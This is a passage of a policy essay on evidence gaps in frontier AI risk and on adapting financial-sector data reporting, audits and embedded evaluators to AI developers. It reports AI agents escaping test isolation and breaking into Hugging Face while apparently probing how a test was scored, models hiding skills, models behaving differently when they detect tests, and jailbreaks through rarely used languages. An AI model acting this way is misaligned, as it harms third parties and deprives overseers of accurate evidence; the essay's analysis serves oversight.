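Nobody knows how often a real model would hide a skill, so evaluators cannot do this calculation with any confidence. Researchers hope to get around the problem by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, or by looking for signs of dishonesty in its internal activity. The United Nations Panel considered the first method promising if the written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

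Current methods also cannot measure the likelihood that people will lose control of an advanced AI system. Bank supervisors can use decades of defaults to work out how often property loans go bad, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control. Experts can offer estimates, though Ziosi and colleagues add that the limits of expert judgement on frontier AI remain underexplored. Developers also cannot give the kind of numerical assurance that regulators often require in mature safety-critical industries.

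An AI test that fills a gap today may need replacing in two or three years, whereas a house price index can stay useful for decades. According to the UN Panel, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent by mid-2026. With scores that high, researchers can hardly use the test to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

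### People could measure it but rarely do

Researchers know, at least in outline, how to test whether a model helps a novice carry out an attack. They recruit two similar groups, give only one the model, and compare how well they do on a harmless substitute for the real task. If 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the model has tripled the success rate.

Ziosi and colleagues found that evaluations with a representative number of human participants are rare beyond basic red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. These larger studies are slow and expensive, and can be risky to run in areas close to national security. Developers more often test what the model can do by itself. Those tests are cheaper but provide less evidence about what a person could do with the model's help, which the Panel needs to know for its item on chemical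 and biological misuse.

Evidence is also missing on how safe models are in less common languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers build and test models in only a small fraction of them. The United Nations Panel reported that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Testers could measure this by translating existing safety tests, but they would need fluent speakers to check the results because machine translation can make serious errors. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, it has turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides.

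Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data. The lack of evidence on these languages therefore also matters outside the countries where they are common. Filling this gap is easier than estimating the likelihood of losing control of AI, because it mostly takes money and people.

### Developers know and outsiders do not

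Developers usually tell outsiders little about the data they used to train their models. They have some good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping the model secure, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted material.

Training data also matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data. When a model refuses to answer a question about a dangerous virus, the developer may have removed that knowledge before training, in which case even a clever user may have little to extract. Or the developer may only have taught the model to refuse, and a user may find a way to get the knowledge out. An outsider who knows nothing about the training data can't easily tell which is the case.

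Outsiders also know little about where and how people use the models. According to Ziosi and colleagues, researchers often have to piece this together from surveys, public registers and companies' voluntary reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised usage statistics. Ziosi and colleagues describe a breakdown of use by industry, country and type of application, which would closely resemble the institution-to-aggregate data that the largest banks report.

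Usage matters because some failures hardly show up in tests. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make mistakes such as giving unsafe medical advice or confirming false beliefs, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

Developers do not have all the evidence either, so even full reports from every developer would be incomplete. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model has its own records of what patients asked. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot monitor how those models are used.

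The causes of missing evidence can overlap. Outside testers typically send a model questions and read its answers, and Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that this method alone misses risks. Deeper access to the model and its training data might let researchers measure some of what now looks unmeasurable. But a law that requires developers to report can only produce information they already have or could obtain.

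### What developers must report in the EU

The EU has the broadest reporting rules. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine companies.

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Act requires every provider to document its models for the authorities or for companies that build on them, and to publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

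A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. They also promise to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The code calls for independent outside assessors in certain conditions, but their independence needs checking. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication.

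In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that leading developers had received requests, but did not name them. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Some of these companies may still have had time to publish summaries, because the deadline for models already on the market in August 2025 is August 2027.

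Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since the 29th was a Saturday.

It is also unclear how much pressure the companies were under to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that, for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine for a misleading reply. It is less certain whether this also applies to requests about general-purpose models.

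Most of what the AI Office collects will stay with European authorities. The Commission has its own scientific panel of 60 independent experts, separate from the UN Scientific Panel, to support enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Act's confidentiality article lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have signed a suitable agreement. The UN Scientific Panel would not qualify because it is not a regulator, though its members can read the public summaries of training content.

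### State laws and voluntary reports

Several US states have acted separately. California has SB 53, New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois lawmakers have taken up the subject in SB 315.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report each time they release a new frontier model. They must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

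The law also covers models that the public cannot use. Large developers must regularly send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. Outsiders can't test these systems, so the developer's own assessment may be the only evidence of their risks.

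The incident reports and internal assessments are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass them to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention international bodies. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will handle oversight. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so some of its staff know how to handle confidential reports from companies.

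The Hiroshima Process is voluntary. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started it and agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In 2025 the OECD launched a common questionnaire on how organisations identify and manage risks, and it publishes the answers online.

| Channel | Who reports what | To whom | Binding? | What an international panel can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
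| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models: documentation and training summaries. The most advanced: also risks and serious incidents | AI Office, companies that build on the models, and the public | The Act is, the code is not | Published summaries |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers: safety plans, model reports, incidents, risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services and the public | Yes | Published plans and reports, plus anonymised incident summaries from 2027 |
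| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers: safety plans and incidents | Department of Financial Services and the public | Yes, from January 2027 | Published plans |
| Hiroshima Process | Organisations that choose to take part: answers on risk management | OECD, which publishes them | No | Everything submitted for publication |

The UN Scientific Panel can read all the published Hiroshima answers, which companies write about themselves and for which they face no legal penalty. It has no right to see the confidential reports on incidents and internal models. The Panel noted that, despite some mandatory disclosure, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

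There are also public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that the entries may reflect what attracted attention rather than what was most common or most serious. If entries doubled in a year, incidents might have doubled too, or people might just have reported more of them.

### What the Hugging Face incident revealed

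Between 11 and 13 July 2026, somebody broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably done it during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to 高, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside the test environment. One model can run as many agents at once.

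On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports on the incident. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored.

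Before July, outsiders did not know that the isolation could fail on such a scale, or that hundreds of agents might join in an attack nobody had asked for. The UN Scientific Panel had warned about interactions between agents only days earlier, but as a general possibility and not as one of its seven areas.

The incident also suggests that developers don't always have the information outsiders lack. Although OpenAI ran the test, it needed a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were responsible. Much of the evidence was presumably in the company's records before anyone put it together. AIG's headquarters had a similar problem with its subsidiaries in 2008. If OpenAI had filled in a form on 14 July about whether its agents had attacked anyone, it might have given a wrong answer in good faith.

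Anthropic disclosed more cases on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. Nobody outside the company could have counted the April incidents for about three months or more.

It is not clear how well the official channels worked. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. But a Euractiv headline says OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both can be true if the notice arrived after the blog post, or if it reached the Commission but not Parliament.

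The break-in hurt nobody, so California's SB 53 might not have required a report, even though researchers learned a great deal from the incident about how agents behave. Under the law, most types of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

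The investigations explain one event in detail, but they can't show how common such events are. Estimating that requires knowing how many similar tests developers ran without trouble, which a channel for reporting only incidents doesn't collect. Four known break-ins in 100 test runs would be alarming, while four in 100,000 would suggest a rarer failure.

### The FSB's indicators for AI in finance

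The FSB, one of the DGI's sponsors, has started to look for evidence gaps on AI, though only in finance. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, examined how financial authorities track AI use by banks, insurers and other firms. It found that many were still at an early stage. They lacked data, and they had no common definitions for comparing firms or countries.

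The FSB suggested indicators that authorities could use, including indirect ones where direct figures are unavailable. Its case study was financial firms' dependence on outside suppliers of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code.

Suppose 50 banks buy AI tools from 20 software companies, and 15 of those companies have built their tools on the same model. A fault in that model could disrupt most of the banks on the same day, even though each bank sees a market with plenty of competing suppliers. To find this shared dependence, a supervisor has to ask the banks who supplies their suppliers and then compare the answers.

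The concern is realistic. The United Nations Panel reported that the three largest companies hold more than 60 per cent of the market for access to general-purpose models through software connections. Bengio and colleagues warned that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses.

Financial authorities are well placed to collect this information because they already have power over the banks. They can learn which banks use a developer's model without the developer's cooperation, much as they can learn about an unregulated fund from the banks that lend to it.

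The indicators still leave most questions about frontier AI unanswered. A count of banks that depend on a model could help a supervisor judge how much damage its failure would do, but it would not show how likely the model is to fail or whether criminals could use it to attack those banks.

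## Whether the same process could work for frontier AI

A search by name and by topic found no published proposal to copy the Data Gaps Initiative for frontier AI, though one may exist. The closest proposals draw on other parts of the financial system. In a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman suggested a body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to watch for AI crises and help governments respond.

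*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts Basel III, the bank capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, to AI. Under this plan, developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government office, which would pass the reports to experts who could act on them. Developers with riskier models would have to test more and accept tighter controls, much as banks with riskier assets must hold more capital.

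These controls depend on figures that nobody collects yet. Mehta acknowledges that banks had reported to regulators for decades before anyone could measure the links between the largest banks, and that the AI equivalents don't exist. A process like the DGI would therefore have to come first, to settle what to collect and how.

### A mandate, users and a ranking

The DGI began when the G20 told two bodies to find the gaps and report back by a specified meeting. No group of governments seems to have given such an order for frontier AI. The UN General Assembly came closest when it created the UN Scientific Panel, but the Panel cannot assign work to anyone. The G20 could assign this work, and its members include the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models.

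The G20 acted in 2009 in response to the financial crisis. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that many industries got rigorous outside checks only after serious accidents. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after one killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was a partial exception. The United States began certifying aircraft in 1926 with support from industry leaders, who thought flying would not succeed commercially without federal safety standards. Some AI developers now make a similar argument, so a mandate might not have to wait for a catastrophe.

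The next step would be to consult users, meaning officials who make decisions about AI. A health ministry might need to know whether to tighten controls on ordering DNA, and a cybersecurity agency might need to know how quickly hospitals must fix their software. The FSB held a small consultation of this kind in spring 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), it asked its members about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model and planned to share what it learned with regulators and central bankers. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier AI, but the FSB was considering only steps within its own mandate. Nobody has held the equivalent of the 2009 users' conference for all the public bodies that AI affects.

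Such a conference would have to allow for users who know little about the technology. The United Nations Panel reported that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The organisers could ask officials which decisions they can't make, then let specialists work out which data would help.

Developers would need to take part earlier than the banks did, because they have so much of the expertise. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that more than 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates went into industry in 2022. Developers could say what they can measure without deciding which gaps matter most.

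Lists of gaps already exist, but nobody has turned them into a ranking with deadlines. A single ranking could repeat a problem with the DGI, where the easier work finished first and made overall progress look better than it was. It would be safer to group the gaps by cause and rank each group separately, because a reporting form would only collect guesses about things nobody can measure yet, such as the chance of losing control of an AI system.

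### Who could lead

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative published a report on how to organise international assessments of AI. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, the report recommended a fairly slow UN process to build agreement among governments, and a separate group of experts to assess extreme risks more quickly. It considered the OECD, a network of government AI safety institutes, and the International Science Council as hosts for the faster work, but found no obvious choice.

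The UN Scientific Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* now do something like these two jobs, but both mainly assess existing evidence. A counterpart to the DGI would also have to define new data and get someone to collect them.

Government testing institutes have the most relevant technical experience. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. South Korea and Singapore have jointly tested whether AI agents leak data. The OECD has experience with common questionnaires, but China belongs to neither the OECD nor the network of testing institutes. The UN Scientific Panel has two members each from China and the United States, but they serve as individuals and cannot commit their governments.

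Several bodies can share the work. In finance, the IMF and FSB managed the list, the FSB designed the bank template and the BIS held the data. For AI, the Panel could keep the list and the testing institutes could write the forms, but there is still no institution that several governments trust to hold confidential reports.

The 2023 paper *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggested a Commission on Frontier AI that could identify where international efforts would help, if it could keep politics out of its work. A body that only lists gaps is more likely to manage this than one that also decides whether a company may release a model.

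### What a reporting form would have to say

The EU already requires evaluations, but two developers could both comply and still produce results that can't be compared. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), developers that sign the EU's code of practice must carry out "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", using methods such as question sets, benchmarks and red-teaming.

The table below is an illustration of one entry in a common template. The model, the task and the result are invented.

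| Field | Illustrative entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, internal build of 3 March | A later build may behave differently |
| Task set | Task 17 of a shared, unpublished set: break into a simulated company network | Another task could be easier, and the model may have seen a published one in training |
| Tools | Command line and a standard agent program, two hours per attempt | Better tools or more time can raise the score |
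| Attempts | One per trial, 200 trials | Extra attempts raise the chance of success, and extra trials make the estimate more reliable |
| Safeguards | Off | With safeguards off, the test shows what the model can do. With them on, it shows what a user can get from it |
| Assessor | Outside laboratory, paid by the developer, no access to the model's internals | The assessor may have a conflict of interest or may miss something |
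| Result | Success in 60 of 200 trials (30%) | This figure means little without the other fields |

Suppose developer B tests its own model on the same task under the same conditions, except that it allows ten attempts in each trial, and reports 60 per cent success. Model A is probably more capable, even though model B's reported success rate is twice as high.

Model A fails a single attempt 70 per cent of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is:

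1 − 0.7^10 = 97 per cent

Model B fails all ten attempts 40 per cent of the time. Its chance of success in a single attempt is therefore:

1 − 0.4^(1/10) = 9 per cent

So model A is more than three times as likely to succeed on any one attempt. Checking the figures would not fix the original comparison, because both developers reported accurately but used different definitions of success. Definitions therefore have to come before data collection.

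A one-attempt success rate can be converted into a rate for several attempts only for a single task, not for an average across tasks. If a developer reports a 30 per cent success rate across 100 tasks, its model might have a 30 per cent chance of solving each one, or always solve 30 and never solve the other 70. With ten attempts at each task, the score would rise to about 97 per cent in the first case and stay at 30 per cent in the second. A useful reporting form would therefore include separate results for each task.

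It would also need the number of trials, because a model that fails all 20 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

The most useful success rate depends on the decision it will inform. If an attacker can try again with little effort or risk, officials need to know the chance of success within ten or a hundred attempts. If the first failure would alert the victim, the single-attempt rate is more useful. Testers can't choose which rate to report without knowing how officials will use it.

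Even with all these fields, the comparison might not hold for long. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* says that researchers don't yet understand how changes made after the main training, such as new tools or better prompts, will affect a model's performance. A score is evidence about a model with a particular set of tools, and someone may soon build better ones.

Officials and developers might disagree about who should write the form. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that reporting requirements should be quite specific, and that regulators can write them without leaving the job to standard-setting bodies, where industry tends to have more influence. But the bank template is a reason to allow some negotiation, because a trial with the banks led the FSB to drop details of little use. Developers could similarly test a draft form on one model before regulators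 finalized it.

Mehta proposes combining test results into a few scores. One counts the hours experts have spent attacking a model, with less weight for testers who have limited access or independence. Under Mehta's weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can only send the model questions would count as 200 hours, while 300 hours by independent testers with full access to its internals would count as 300. The idea is sensible, but the weights are placeholders, and a developer could raise its score by paying for many hours of repetitive testing.

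Banks have gamed similar measures. The capital a bank must hold depends on its risk-weighted assets, and some banks chose assumptions that made these look small. Regulators responded by requiring a bank's figure to be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard method. If a bank's own method gives $50 billion and the standard one gives $100 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests that developers similarly publish both their own scores and standard ones, so that outsiders can see the difference.

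### Pooling the reports

Suppose developer A finds a trick that gets around its model's safeguards and fixes the problem quietly. A month later, developer B finds that the same trick works on its own model. Neither knows that the weakness is common, and a third developer may not have found it. In Mehta's plan, a government office that received both reports would notice the match and warn other developers. This is the closest AI counterpart to the International Data Hub, which can show that many banks rely on one insurer.

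Proposals for confidential reporting to governments go back several years. Anthropic (2023) suggested that developers register large training runs with their home government before starting them, and give details of the type of model, the computers and the safety plans. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) supported reporting safety information to trusted people in government and industry. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposed cross-border reporting and the monitoring of high-risk models, citing international nuclear inspections and the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents as precedents.

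Some national authorities now receive this kind of information, but they appear to have no international agreement to combine it. The hub's rules on reciprocity would also be hard to copy. They worked because eleven jurisdictions had bank data to exchange. If each country had to contribute data on a frontier developer, the members would mainly be the United States and China.

A collection of reports on how to defeat safeguards would also attract thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, different attackers later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but an organisation that held secrets from every developer would be a much more valuable target.

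### Checking what developers report

If a bank's report looks wrong, a supervisor can inspect its books. Two proposals, audits and embedded evaluators, would let outsiders check AI developers.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outsiders verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to non-public information. They would examine the whole company, because a safe public model reveals little about a more capable one used internally.

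Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out significant deception. They recommend the lowest level for frontier AI generally. For the leading developers, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal, which would give auditors more access and a broader look at the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

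As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access to models than ordinary customers did. They typically tested a model once, even though the developer might soon change it. Confidential contracts usually set the terms of their work, and developers had a lot of influence over what the evaluators published.

Financial audits show that outsiders can review sensitive records, but a company gains influence over an auditor it pays. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to prevent accounting scandals. They call for requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, looking for other ways to pay them, and creating a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

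Audits wouldn't replace a common template. An auditor might find that two developers had both described their tests honestly, but that their results still couldn't be compared because they had allowed different numbers of attempts. Without audits, a developer could fill in the template correctly for the tests it chose to report and leave out the others.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company for longer. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He cited bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

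Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms:

- Six METR employees have a desk, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.
- They generally can't see customer data, protected exchanges with lawyers or the design of the models. Anthropic says it will try to share design details when the stakes justify it.
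- METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove passages only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.
- The team must keep its work from other METR staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Critics doubted that this would be much of a check. Before the team started, SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few people and close social ties to developers' staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will struggle just to read what it produces. He noted that large banks get whole teams of examiners.

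METR's earlier work offers a partial answer. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, it saw five passages that the public version left out and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see. Readers still have to trust METR on those points. METR also reported about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably hire more people.

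But the reply doesn't address the question of authority. A bank examiner works for the state, and a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a report. The wall around METR's team also prevents it from doing the hub's job. Even if every developer admitted evaluators on the same terms, someone outside would still have to compare their findings.

### Reviewing progress

The UN Scientific Panel could provide the yearly review, since it already has to report every year and plans shorter updates in between. The review could show which gaps had closed and who was responsible for the rest. The panel currently has no agreed targets to score anyone against.

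A yearly check may also be too slow for individual models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. A template entry could work the same way. If a developer gave model A new tools, for example, its entry for the break-in task would lapse until someone repeated the test.

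### Where finance and AI differ

The bank template worked because supervisors could order banks to complete it. In the United States, neither CAISI nor the commerce department's export control bureau, the two agencies in Mehta's plan, has the power to make developers report AI incidents. But a plan can start before agencies have all the powers it needs. Many non-banks had no supervisor in 2009, when the G20 initiative began, and laws in the EU, California and New York already make AI developers report some information. These laws leave gaps, particularly for models that a company uses only internally, but lack of authority now seems a weaker objection than it was before they passed.

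Most financial statistics are measured in money, but AI capability has no common unit. An authority can add $2 billion of loans to $3 billion of bonds, but it can't meaningfully add a 30 per cent success rate in hacking to a 20 per cent rate in biology. Some useful financial measures aren't simple sums of money either. Bad-loan ratios are percentages, and risk-weighted assets are estimates that depend on judgement. Developers could likewise report comparable success rates on shared tasks without combining them into one number.

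This reply holds for comparing data but not for checking that they are complete. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so if an item is left out, the accounts usually won't balance. Mehta notes that AI has no such accounting identity to audit. If a developer runs ten tests and reports only the nine reassuring ones, nothing in the report will look wrong. To find the omission, auditors or embedded evaluators would have to check the developer's internal test records.

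The small number of developers is partly an advantage, because a form for frontier AI could start with perhaps a dozen companies, whereas the FSB had to design one for 28 banks in many countries. But it also makes it almost impossible to publish totals without revealing individual companies' figures. If a country has only two frontier developers, each could subtract its own figure from the national total to find the other's, as two banks could.

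Most of these companies are in two rival countries, the United States and China, which matters more. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei called for slower development, Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to shut China out of global AI governance. Neither government is likely to give the other a list of weaknesses in its country's best models.

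The United States and China may still be willing to share something narrower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed American steps to set up an incident reporting line with China. Other countries could also pool data without either government's full participation, just as the bank hub operated without some of the largest banks. A hub without China could still cover many of the leading developers, but one without the United States would be much less useful.

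The difference in speed may be the hardest to overcome. The first stage of the bank template took three years and five months from the original recommendation. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for as long as the template took, the tasks would become roughly 60 to 1,200 times as long. A test that was difficult when negotiations began would probably be too easy to be useful by the time reporting started.

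The best reply is to separate the reporting form from the tests. Fields such as the model version and number of attempts should stay useful even when every task has changed. Mehta would review the form at least once a year and allow emergency changes when a new kind of risk appears. To keep results comparable, testers could run several models on both the old and new tasks for one round, much as statisticians overlap two price indices. This might solve the problem of outdated tests, but governments would still have to agree on the first form far more quickly than they did in finance.

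Some AI data are also dangerous or commercially valuable. Bank data were sensitive too, and the hub has pooled them since 2013. A template for AI could include success rates without the instructions that produced them, and Mehta would leave out user data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But unlike a list of a bank's lenders, which becomes less harmful with age, a working method for making a pathogen could be just as dangerous in twenty years, so some test results should probably never leave the national authority.

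Governments could misuse the data as well. Mehta warns that an office with this much information might spy on developers, pressure them to help intelligence services or punish those out of political favour. A less well-meaning government could later inherit a system that companies had joined voluntarily. Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, and an expiry date that would end the system unless lawmakers renewed it. These would help where courts can enforce them.

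Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Banks can also make themselves look safer, for example by cutting their borrowing just before a reporting date. Supervisors can respond by asking for daily averages, and AI evaluators can compare test results with records of real use. Unlike a loan, however, a model can itself react to being examined, and it may detect a test that its developer thought was realistic. A template can record how testers looked for this behaviour, but it can't make up for the lack of a reliable way to detect it.

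Mehta considers a more general objection, that ratios and scores could make AI oversight look rigorous even if it lacks the conditions that make such tools work in finance. Mehta proposes treating the scores as estimates and testing them in pilot exercises. That is reasonable, provided nobody uses a score to approve a model before the pilots show that the score is meaningful.

### Three possible designs

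Governments could adopt the process in part. The table compares three designs, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

| Design | What it could deliver | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of gaps | Ranked questions, named bodies and deadlines | A mandate, a small staff and regular consultation with users |
| List with voluntary templates | Comparable results from developers that take part | Agreed definitions, shared tests, outside checks and enough participants |
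| List with mandatory national collection and international pooling | Results from every developer the laws reach, and warnings about shared weaknesses | Reporting laws, expert staff, a secure hub and an agreement on access |

A public list of evidence gaps could be ready within a year, since the G20's took about seven months. It would help most with gaps that need money or research, such as safety tests in less common languages, because funders could see what was missing. It would not give anyone access to a developer's private records. The list could achieve nothing, like the G22's 1998 proposal for hedge fund data. Naming a lead body for each gap and checking progress every year would reduce that risk and take little effort.

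Voluntary templates would produce new information before any law required it. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* suggested a pilot in which developers would share capability evaluations and figures on computing power with the British government. The existing agreements with CAISI suggest that leading developers might join a similar pilot. Several also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

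But the developers that most need checking might not take part. Brundage and colleagues warn that selective participation can put responsible companies at a disadvantage, since they pay for the checks while others don't. Publishing a list of participants would put some pressure on others to join, but the low turnout for the FSB's securities financing data collection shows that such pressure can be weak.

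A voluntary scheme could also become an excuse to avoid a binding one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to slow development, is currently winning the race. Mehta sees voluntary reporting as a trial that gives lawmakers a tested form to adopt. Lawmakers would be more likely to adopt it if there were a fixed date for deciding whether to make it compulsory.

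Mandatory collection could cover developers that would never volunteer data, as well as internal models. Some developers now support parts of this approach. Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose results and incidents. In November 2026, Amodei outlined possible legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

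Support for the law in principle leaves its contents open. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter post that criticises the company, reports that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. A single federal form could make reports easier to compare, but if it required less than the states do, officials would lose information they already receive.

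Pooling data internationally would be the slowest part. A few authorities could start by exchanging only reports of tricks that defeat safeguards on more than one developer's models. They would benefit early, because each could warn its own developers, and they would learn whether they could keep the reports secure before sharing anything more sensitive. Countries without a frontier developer have no reports of their own to offer, but they could contribute testers who speak languages the developers cover badly, or records of harm from hospitals and banks that use the models, and receive warnings in return.
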